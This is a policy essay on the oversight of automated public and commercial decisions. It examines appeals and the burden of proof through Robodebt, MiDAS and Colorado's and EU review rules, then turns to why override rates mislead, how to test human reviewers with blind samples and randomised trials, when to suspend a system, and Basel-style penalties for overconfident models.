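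The workplace evidence is mostly observational, but the agency doesn't need equally strong evidence for every measure. Judging first adds almost no work, because the officer has to read the claim anyway, so a few laboratory results are enough reason to try it. Planted cases add only a little more. Giving officers more time is expensive. At 250 euros an hour, a fourth officer costs 35,000 euros a month and has to prevent at least 35 wrong decisions to be worth hiring. With 360 errors in the queue, that means catching about one more in every ten.

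## Appeals and the burden of proof

Even careful reviewers leave some wrong refusals in place, and the claimant then has to appeal to get them corrected. How much an appeal helps depends on who has to prove what, who reviews the decision and how quickly, and whether the decision takes effect in the meantime.

The burden of proof matters most when a claimant doesn't reply. The invented agency's system recommends refusing 300 deferred claims a month, of which 180 are valid. Suppose the agency asks all 300 claimants for proof of income and 60% send it. If people with valid and invalid claims reply equally often, 72 of the 120 who don't reply have valid claims. An agency that treats silence as proof that a claim is invalid would wrongly refuse all 72, at a cost of 72,000 euros. Having officers investigate the 120 claims would cost 6,000 euros.

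Agencies can still reasonably ask claimants for some proof. A new claimant who rents has the lease and can fairly be expected to show it. The case for asking is much weaker when an agency wants money back or accuses someone of fraud, because the agency is then making the claim, perhaps about a job the person left five years ago. Australia and Michigan both made people disprove such claims, with terrible results.

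### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, the welfare agency spread the total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

Suppose someone earns 12,000 dollars from January to June, loses the job, and claims benefits from July to December, reporting everything correctly. Averaging the earnings over the year gives this person an income of 1,000 dollars a month. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of monthly income above 200, the calculation shows an overpayment of 400 dollars a month, or 2,400 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

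Before Robodebt, officers would often get pay records from the employer when the figures didn't match. Under the scheme, recipients had to get the records themselves. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt, but the scheme went ahead. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

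The agency could also collect before anyone had checked the debt. It seized the tax refund of one recipient, Deanna Amato, who then sued. When it checked her actual pay, it found she owed at most $1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her averaged income could not establish a debt. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the debts wrongly claimed from some 433,000 people at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation.

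An appeal system can correct every case that reaches it without fixing the fault that caused the errors. Recipients could appeal throughout the scheme, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department could have challenged the ruling at the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions, but chose not to, so the ruling helped one person and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

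### MiDAS

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system that accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation, went further than Robodebt because it also judged people's intent. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that the questionnaires often went to online accounts they no longer had reason to check. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be treated as a fraud by default. The claimants also described "income spreading", in which the software averaged earnings over a longer period, much as Robodebt did.

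Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch in the records can't show. An employer may have reported a bonus in the wrong week, or the claimant may have misread the form. A claimant's failure to reply doesn't show intent either, especially if they never saw the question.

Claimants had to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. They had 30 days to appeal. That deadline could already have passed for someone who first learned of the accusation when a tax refund didn't arrive.

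The well-known 93% error rate comes from the unemployment agency's own recheck, not from an outside audit. The agency looked again at 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. Robert Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), gives the results of a fuller recheck:

| How Michigan found fraud | Cases | Wrong findings of fraud |
|---|---|---|
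| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false accusations, or 70% of the total. The recheck was about fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. The error rate was much lower where a person took part, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, the 44% error rate in those cases is dreadful for accusations of fraud, and it shows how little a person's involvement can guarantee.

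### Colorado's review on request

Colorado's new law, which is not yet enforceable, lets people ask for a human review after an automated system has materially influenced a decision against them. According to *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's limits, and must consider "relevant primary evidence". For a rent claim, that would mean checking the payslips themselves as well as the income figure in the agency's database.

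Staney reports that the adopted rules require the organisation to confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in the review. The ban makes sense because people in experiments often followed a machine's wrong advice.

The whole process can take longer than 45 days because the organisation has 30 days to explain the original decision. A tenant refused on 1 March might get the explanation on 31 March, ask for a review that day, and hear the result on 15 May. By then two more months' rent would have fallen due.

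Whether the adverse outcome takes effect during those weeks therefore matters a great deal. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules would have paused it "where possible" until the review was over. The state revised this draft before adopting the rules, so the details may have changed. A pause costs a benefits agency less than it might seem. Suppose 50 tenants appeal against losing 600 euros a month, each review takes 45 days, and 40 appeals succeed. Paying all 50 tenants during the reviews costs 45,000 euros, but the agency owes 36,000 of that anyway. The other 9,000 euros goes to people whose appeals fail, and the agency may recover some of it.

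Under the draft, a person's own statement that data was wrong would also be enough to establish a factual error if the organisation had got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it. The organisation then couldn't hold an unexplained database entry against someone who disputed it, which is close to the opposite of how MiDAS worked.

Zweifel-Keegan notes that the right to correct data doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. A tenant could correct a wrong income figure, but not a prediction of "70% likely to be invalid" that the system calculated from correct figures. The tenant would instead have to ask for a review and explain why the prediction doesn't fit their case.

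Contesting a decision is hard without specific reasons for it. Kerry Thornhill gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment on the October version of the rules. An employer rejects an applicant because its records show four months of relevant experience and it wants twelve. If the employer says only that it considered "employment information", the applicant has nothing to investigate. If it gives the actual reason, the applicant can point to a missing job or argue that other work should count.

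### When a company can say no

Colorado's right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules set out when a company can decline. In the August draft, whether a company could decline depended on factors including the harm, whether it could be reversed, the cost of the review and the size of the organisation. The company had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, a review was presumed reasonable, and the company could refuse only if it showed that a review was impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

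CCIA, the technology trade association, warned in July that review rights would overwhelm companies if they covered routine matters as well as rejections and dismissals, leaving staff less time for the people with the most to lose. This is a fair point about trivial decisions, but it holds only if many people ask for a review. If people appealed against 5% of 1,000 refusals and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 50 hours.

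One of the draft's own examples had a more serious weakness. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. That may be enough for a store card, but a reviewer who checked only the software would have confirmed every Robodebt debt, because that software also worked as its designers intended.

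The draft did require more when a system seemed to lack important information. In another example, a landlord's software counts rental violations against a tenant, although an investigation had found the tenant not at fault. Running the software again would be useless, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. The type of review would therefore depend largely on what kind of problem the reviewer thought it was. A tenant who couldn't say exactly what had gone wrong might easily get the less demanding review.

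California gives businesses more time to handle requests about automated decisions. According to the National Law Review, they have 10 business days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to respond, and they may be able to extend the response deadline by another 45 days.

### Two European designs

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

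This is weaker than Colorado's ban on AI assistance. Software can sort the complaints, summarise them and propose an answer, as long as staff supervise the result. A platform with millions of complaints has good reason to want that help, and a wrongly removed holiday photo doesn't deserve the same attention as a lost home. But one employee supervising thousands of proposed answers could approve them without reading them. The article also requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no fixed deadline. Users who lose can go to an outside dispute body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

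Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. A platform that suspends an account or refuses to pay someone must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for an explanation from a person with the authority to discuss the decision, and can also request a review. The platform then has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

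Getting the reasons on the first day would have made a big difference to drivers like those in the Uber case, who lost income while suspended. Article 10 of the directive also requires that a person make the decision to suspend.

The best part of Article 11 is that it requires more than an individual remedy. When a decision has violated someone's rights, the platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. If Australia had had a duty like this, the tribunal's 2017 ruling might have affected more than one debt.

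| Rule | Who must show what | Effect during the review | Who reviews | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Company must show that a review is unreasonable (August draft) | Paused where possible (August draft) | A trained person, without AI help | 45 days |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | User must give sufficient grounds | Continues | Qualified staff supervise, and software can help | None in days |
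| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform must give reasons and support its reply | Continues | A person at the platform | Two weeks |

For the invented agency, I would combine Colorado's pause with the directive's two-week deadline and its duty to fix the system. Two weeks should be manageable, since 50 one-hour reviews would take about a third of one officer's month. The agency should also have to prove any debt or fraud it alleges, which none of the three rules clearly requires.

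### Denials that hardly anyone appeals

All of these designs depend on people complaining. In American health insurance, few do, even when a lot of money is at stake.

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that compared treatments with a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for them. Where the two didn't match, a company doctor could reject the claims in batches. According to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would be about 100 hours of work, compared with 60,000 hours at the invented agency's 12 minutes per claim. For one type of test, Cigna estimated internally that only 5% of patients would appeal.

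Cigna disputes this, saying that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payments to doctors. It also says the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. That last point is true, but the patient may still get the bill.

California has since required a licensed clinician to make any decision that a treatment isn't medically necessary. This requirement would not by itself prevent what the reporters described, because licensed doctors signed Cigna's denials.

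The lawsuit against UnitedHealth is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families allege that the company used the tool's predictions to cut off payment for nursing-home care against the advice of patients' own doctors. They also allege a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that were reversed on appeal, and say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says that its doctors, not the tool, make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

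*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee report, supports part of the background to these allegations. It reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. That increase is a good reason to look closely at what changed, but it doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the rise or that the additional denials were wrong.

Judges let parts of both lawsuits go ahead in early 2025. At that stage a judge decides whether the allegations would break the law if true, so neither ruling established that they were true. Neither case had reached trial by the start of 2026. The judge in the UnitedHealth case excused the patients from having to finish Medicare's appeals process first, which can take longer than the care they need.

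### What successful appeals can't show

The alleged 90% error rate for nH Predict would follow from appeal outcomes only if appealed denials were typical of all denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and win 90% of those appeals, they reverse 180 denials. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if the 99,800 unappealed denials were all right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

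The invented agency has the same problem with its 50 appeals. Suppose they came from 1,000 refusals, so 950 tenants didn't appeal. If the appeal reviewers got everything right, the 40 successful appeals show that at least 4% of the refusals were wrong, and the ten failed appeals show that at most 99% were. A minister defending the agency could accurately say that only 4% of its refusals are overturned, while a claimants' lawyer could accurately say that 80% of the refusals reviewed on appeal turn out to be wrong. Neither figure is the error rate for all 1,000 refusals.

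The range is too wide to show whether the agency's reviewers are useful. The appeal figures are consistent both with reviewers who make no mistakes, which would leave about 5% of the agency's refusals wrong, and with reviewers who confirm everything the system recommends, which would leave 50% wrong. In the first case, the wrong refusals would be the confident ones that nobody read.

People who appeal usually have some reason to think they will win, such as a document the agency overlooked. So the success rate of appeals probably overstates the overall error rate. It could also understate it, since the claimants with the strongest cases may be too ill to fill in the form or may not read the language it is in.

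Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance version of the US programme for older people, suggest that appealed denials can be wrong far more often than denials overall. The health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that patients or doctors had appealed only about 1% of denials, and that insurers had reversed 75% of those. In a 2022 report, the inspector general found that 13% of a random sample of denied treatment requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The two reports covered different years and defined a wrong denial slightly differently, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of 62 percentage points.

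Counting successful appeals can reward an agency for making appeals difficult. If the agency made the appeal form hard to find on its website and only 25 people used it, 20 might win. The share of its refusals overturned on appeal would fall from 4% to 2%, even though its decisions had not improved.

Officers can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose they re-examine 200 of the 950 and find that 30 (15%) were wrong. Then about 143 of the 950 were probably wrong. Adding the 40 successful appeals gives about 183 wrong refusals out of 1,000, or 18%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 14% to 24%, far narrower than 4% to 99%.

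At 50 euros a review, the check costs 10,000 euros. The agency can also pay the 30 tenants it finds, which could prevent up to 30,000 euros of harm if the money reaches them in time. More than 100 other tenants were probably owed money but did not turn up in either the appeals or the sample.

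## Testing whether the safeguards work

Checking a random sample of refusals gives the agency an error rate for its final decisions, but it doesn't show whether officers are catching the system's mistakes or just approving them. Surveys that ask organisations about their checking can't show whether it caught anything either. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), for example, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking.

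People usually look next at how often reviewers override the system. The software already logs this override rate, but it is easy to misread.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* gives the shares as 2%, 65% and 33%. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, profiling shut large numbers of people out of job programmes and left them no right of appeal.

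Advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of these profiles. Yet AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. A very low override rate can therefore coexist with widespread doubt about the tool. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how the ministry kept the scoring secret, so outsiders couldn't easily check the profiles. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, combined statistics from 100 labour offices with interviews for its report on the system. A test of human review needs both statistics and interviews, because override counts alone don't show why advisers changed so few profiles. The government later decided to scrap the system.

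When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police fill in a questionnaire, and the VioGén system uses it to rate her risk of further violence, from none to extreme. The rating determines how much protection she gets.

The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers leave 95% of its scores unchanged. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the figure from a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona, so it predates at least two revisions of the questionnaire. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). At one point Eticas writes that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. An overall change rate of 5% could mean that every officer changes about one score in twenty, or that a few officers change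 many and the rest change none. An agency should check each officer's rate before interpreting the average.

Some overrides are also disastrous. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry responsible for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The VioGén software had rated her risk as low, and officers lowered it to the bottom level, "not appreciated", without making further inquiries. In a count of overrides, that would look like independent judgment. Eticas writes that officers can only raise a score, so the rule may have changed between that case and its audit. Spain overhauled VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports. The new version has no "not appreciated" level, according to El Periódico de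 Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

Counting overrides can also miss a person's influence. VioGén's officers mark each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can mark a doubtful indicator as present, which raises the score without an override. The Polish interview left similar room for judgment, because an adviser had to fit each client's situation into a fixed list of answers.

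### Two agencies with the same rate

Imagine two more benefits agencies, Northtown and Southtown. In each, officers review 10,000 claims and override the system on 3% of them.

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 300 | 1,500 |
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Errors that officers fix | 300 | 200 |
| Right answers that officers spoil | 0 | 100 |
| Errors left after review | 0 | 1,400 |

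Northtown's officers correct every error the system makes and introduce none. Southtown's officers catch 13% of the system's errors and wrongly change one correct decision for every two errors they fix, so review only lowers the error rate from 15% to 14%. An auditor who knew only the override rates would rate the two agencies equally.

Re-examining a sample of accepted claims would distinguish Southtown from Northtown. Southtown's officers accepted 9,700 of the system's answers, and 1,300 of those (13.4%) were wrong. A careful check of 400 accepted claims, picked at random, would find about 54 errors. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 10% to 17%, which would clearly show a serious problem. The same check at Northtown would find no errors, making an error rate above about 0.75% unlikely. At 50 euros a claim, each sample of 400 would cost 20,000 euros to check.

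The override rate is more useful when the agency already knows how often the system errs. If an acceptance test has shown that Southtown's system is wrong 15% of the time, officers who override 3% of its answers must be leaving at least 12% of all answers wrong, even if every override is right. But a 15% override rate wouldn't show that officers had fixed every error, because they could reach the same rate by overriding claims at random.

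For the same reason, setting a target for overrides would be a mistake. To meet a target of 10%, Northtown's officers would have to override 700 correct answers.

### A testing plan

The main test is a blind second review. A second officer decides the claim without seeing the system's answer or the first officer's decision. A senior officer then investigates any disagreement without knowing who gave which answer.

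The sample should come from several groups of claims, because errors in different directions harm different people. Suppose that the original invented agency's officers handle a month's 2,000 deferred claims like this:

| System's recommendation | Claims | Overrides | Overrides that were right | System errors officers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 300 | 200 | 160 | 20 |
| Pay | 1,700 | 100 | 60 | 120 |

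Overall, 73% of the overrides were right, and officers cut the errors from 360 to 220. But officers were less accurate when they refused claims that the system would have paid. Of those 100 claims, 40 were valid. These 40 claimants would have been better off without a reviewer, and they make up two thirds of the 60 people wrongly refused.

To find this out, the agency could re-examine all 100 of those overrides, all 100 refusals that officers accepted, 100 of the 200 overrides that turned a refusal into a payment, and 300 of the accepted payments. These 600 reviews would take 120 hours and cost 30,000 euros, plus the senior officer's time. Repeating them every quarter would take 40 hours a month, which four officers can fit in. Because the agency would re-examine a larger share of some groups than others, it would have to weight the results by the size of each group before calculating an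 overall error rate.

Claims decided without an officer's review need to be sampled and checked separately, with planted errors mixed in to keep the checkers alert. Error estimates from appeals can't replace this sample, because claimants don't appeal when they are wrongly paid.

The agency should look at the spread of review times as well as the average. An average of 12 minutes could mean 12 minutes for every claim, or two minutes for half of them and 22 for the rest. Very short times are more informative than long ones. If reading a file takes five minutes, an officer who approved it in one didn't read it, but an officer who took 12 may have spent the time on something else.

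Comparing review times and overrides with the workload also helps. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police relied more on VioGén's scores when the pandemic increased their work. If overrides fall during a busy month while the system and the mix of claims stay the same, officers are probably checking less.

**Results by group.** The agency has to test for differences between groups in the final decision, after the officer has acted. Talia Gillis's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (ECGI, 2022) criticises rules such as Canada's for demanding bias tests of the algorithm alone when a person makes the decision. A formal model by Gillis, Spiess and McLaughlin shows that removing a protected characteristic from the software's inputs may fail to reduce the gap between groups, or even widen it, if the person reading the output is biased. An agency's software could therefore pass a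 bias test while the agency still treats the groups unequally.

Small groups need to make up a larger share of the sample than they do of all claims. If a check of 400 accepted claims included 40 from recent immigrants and found four errors among them, the true error rate for that group could be from about 4% to 23%. With 200 such claims and 20 errors, the range would be about 7% to 15%.

Outside researchers can test safeguards only if they have the data. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that a University of Valencia study coordinated by Martínez Garay found signs of weaker protection for women born outside Spain. The researchers warn that their data were very incomplete, and they consider it a serious problem that nobody outside the ministry can determine whether protection is in fact weaker for these women. Catalonia's government is more open.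 It publishes anonymised data on RisCanvi, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, so any researcher can analyse how the tool treats different groups.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Blind review works for rent claims because a careful officer can usually establish whether a claim was valid. Many systems predict something that hasn't happened yet, so the agency has to wait for the outcome. But the agency's own decision often determines whether it can observe that outcome. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. A bank never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid. The data therefore contain outcomes for some decisions and not for others, which is called the selective-labels problem.

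Leaving out cases with unknown outcomes can be very misleading. Suppose a judge jails defendants who seem agitated in court, and the risk score doesn't account for agitation. The low-scoring defendants who go free are then unusually calm, so the score looks better at picking safe people than it is. If the court later released everyone with a low score, a larger share of them would get into trouble than in the recorded cases.

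Comparing decision-makers is a partial remedy. In the New York bail study discussed earlier, Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in how many defendants judges release. What happens with the extra people a lenient judge releases gives some idea of what similar people jailed by a strict judge would have done if released. This works only if the judges see similar defendants and the lenient judge isn't much better at identifying who is safe to release.

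VioGén has a related problem, because police act on its predictions. Suppose 100 women have a high score, and 30 of them would suffer another attack without protection. If police protection prevents 20 of those attacks, the records show 10 attacks and 90 apparent false alarms, 20 of which are the system's successes. Martínez Garay's team found that VioGén is good at identifying low risk, but that many women with high scores suffer no further attack. The team thinks protection probably explains part of this. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the system, explains that its designers also chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer women in danger.

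Looking only at the worst outcomes is also misleading. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and The New York Times found that 55 of the women (56%) had a score of negligible or low risk. But about 87% of VioGén's active cases in 2021 were at those two levels, so the women who died had higher scores as a group than women in the system generally, and the 56% figure does not prove that the score is worthless. The comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years. Martínez Garay's team also urges caution because killings are so rare that any tool will miss some of them and raise many false alarms.

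An experiment could separate the effect of the score from the effect of protection, but police can't withhold protection from women at random. For bail, courts have found it acceptable to randomise whether the judge sees the score.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the score and its recommendation. The judge then decided whether to require cash bail or release the defendant without it.

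The trial didn't remove the selective-labels problem, since nobody could see how a defendant on whom the judge imposed cash bail would have behaved without it. But randomisation makes it possible to work out which group of decisions was better. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
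| Of these, got into trouble | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, stayed out of trouble | 560 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge with the score released 20 more of these people, so that judge must have imposed cash bail needlessly on about 20 fewer. Both judges made the same number of mistaken releases, so the score prevented about 20 mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though we still don't know how many of the people with cash bail didn't need it.

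In the real trial, receiving the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The researchers also compared the judge with the score on its own, which was harder because no defendant's bail depended on the score alone. Where the score recommended release but the judge imposed cash bail, they could not observe what would have happened under release, so they could calculate only a range for how well the score would have done. Even so, following the score automatically generally looked worse than leaving the decision to the judge, with or without the score. The score also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

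This seems to contradict the New York simulation, in which a model did much better than the judges. But that model was built from a large set of local cases, while Dane County used a simple score designed for use in many places. An agency can't learn much about its own software from either result. The comparison of three options is still worth copying, because testing only the officer with the score can't show which of them is responsible for the result.

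The invented agency could run its own version of the court experiment by hiding the system's recommendation on a random half of the 2,000 deferred claims. Unlike the court, the agency could establish the right answer for every claim, including the refused ones, through careful investigation. Investigating a month's claims would cost at least 100,000 euros. One month would be enough to detect a large difference, such as 7% errors in one half and 11% in the other, but reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 11% would take more than a year. An agency that can't afford this should at least avoid claiming that the recommendation helps.

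### Proof before adoption

Governments have rarely asked for such evidence. Of the 41 policies in the survey mentioned earlier, Green classified 20 as restricting "solely" automated decisions, 14 as stressing that officials keep their discretion, and 7 as asking for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found no policy that required testing how people work with an algorithm before an agency starts using it.

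Green especially criticizes treating overrides as a safeguard. Some regulators suggest in their guidance that a system's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. Green replies that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only when people regularly overrule it. Detroit's police chief admitted that the force's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, yet blamed a wrongful arrest on sloppy detective work.

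Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested system could do most of the checking of whether a rent claim matches a payslip, because that needs little discretion. Deciding whether two people live together as a couple needs much more, so a person should do it, with the algorithm's help only if research shows that the help improves the decision.

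The agency would then test how people and the algorithm perform together, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how officials use the system.

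The main objection is that Green holds new systems to a standard that existing practice has never met. Nobody made benefits offices prove that officers working alone decide claims well, and delay can be expensive. The invented agency's system saves up to 260,000 euros a month compared with paying every claim unread, so six months of testing would cost up to 1.56 million euros. This is a good reason to test quickly, or to introduce the system in a random half of local offices and compare the results. It does little to justify skipping the test, because the 260,000-euro estimate depends on officers catching every error among the deferred claims, and the test would check whether they do.

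A laboratory result may also not last. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits after a few years of using a risk score, and a short experiment would not have shown this. Green is right to call for continued monitoring, but the need for it makes the initial proof less decisive than it sounds.

Green may be too pessimistic about people as well. The evidence of harmful overrides comes largely from experiments in which people had no information that the algorithm lacked, and from judges who may have been pursuing aims other than accuracy. Allegheny County's call screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception, did catch faulty scores. But their success is still a reason to test each arrangement, because nobody could have predicted it.

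Public approval is the least convincing part, because a city council that meets twice a month may approve a 200-page report as carelessly as a tired officer approves a refusal. Still, publishing the report lets claimants' groups and journalists check it.

### Who tests the testers

An agency that tests its own safeguards has an obvious interest in passing. Laux, who with Baum distinguished gates from switches, borrows an answer from democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI from this idea. At the invented agency, they might look like this:

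| Principle | What the agency could do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Publish evidence that its officers catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | Change the outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have three people settle disputed test cases |
| Limited powers | Keep the auditor separate from the managers who run the system |
| Accountability in law | Let claimants complain or sue when review fails |
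| Transparency | Publish test results in language that claimants can follow |

Some of these measures conflict. An auditor who expects to be rehired may go easy on the agency. Rotating auditors helps, but each new one has to learn the system from scratch. Laux accepts this trade-off and suggests requiring a minimum level of competence. A panel of three is better than a panel of two because two people who disagree have no majority, but it costs 50% more.

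Laux also points out a limit to Green's demand for proof. People agree fairly easily on what counts as a safe result, such as fewer injuries. They disagree much more about what counts as a fair one, and a report full of statistics can hide that disagreement. The agency can measure how many valid claims its officers refuse, but testing can't settle how many wrong refusals are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue. Somebody with the authority to make that choice should make it openly.

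### When to suspend a system

The agency should decide before the first test which results would make it stop. Otherwise its managers will be tempted to explain away each bad result, especially once they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Reasonable conditions for the invented agency would be:

- **Too many automatic errors.** The system should wrongly pay about 0.25% of the claims it pays without review. A quarterly sample of 300 should therefore contain about one error, and five or more would happen by chance only about once in a thousand samples. If that happens, the agency stops automatic payments at that confidence level.
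- **Review that doesn't help.** If officers' overrides spoil as many claims as they fix, the agency changes the review before relying on it any further. If officers do at least as well without the system's recommendation, it switches the recommendation off.
- **Unequal errors.** If one group has clearly more wrong refusals than others, by more than chance can explain, automatic refusals stop for everyone until the agency finds the cause.
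- **Doubtful legality.** A ruling or serious legal advice against the method stops it at once, whatever the error rate. Robodebt's managers had such advice before the scheme began.
- **Missing tests.** If the agency can't produce the quarterly results, it suspends automatic refusals. Without this condition, an agency could avoid a bad result by not looking.

Suspension has to be practical, or nobody will order it. Having officers decide all 10,000 claims would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 14 people, but the agency has four. Smaller steps take much less time. Officers can review the 100 confident refusals in 20 hours, and hiding recommendations on deferred claims adds no reviews. If automatic payments have to stop, the agency can keep paying existing claimants, move officers to new claims and check the rest later.

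Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system's savings should have the power to suspend it. That person should also decide when it can restart, after a test on new claims. The claims need to be new because a supplier that has seen the failed sample can fix those errors without fixing the fault that produced them.

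## Penalising organisations for overconfident systems

Even when tests show that its system is overconfident, an agency may prefer to leave it that way. Reporting 96% confidence instead of 70% on the 200 hardest claims saves the agency 10,000 euros a month on reviews, while the extra errors do 100,000 euros of harm. Claimants lose money from wrong refusals, and nobody records wrong payments as losses unless someone finds them. A supplier that earns a fee for every claim its software decides has an even simpler reason to report high confidence.

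The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection therefore has to exceed what the overconfidence saves. If an auditor would notice in one month out of four, the penalty has to exceed 40,000 euros each time just to cancel the saving. To make the agency account for the full 100,000 euros of harm, the penalty would have to be 400,000 euros.

### The Basel test for banks

Bank regulators have the most developed penalty for overconfident systems. A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is money from its owners that can absorb losses. Large banks can use their own models to help calculate how much they need. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains if its model makes its trading look safe.

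Regulators check the model using value-at-risk (VaR), the loss the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank's VaR is 10 million euros and it loses 12 million on Tuesday, Tuesday counts as an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, turns the number of exceptions into a multiplier on the capital requirement. The multipliers below come from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, and the probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

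| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Extra capital | Chance that a sound model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | None | 100% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% | 0.4% |
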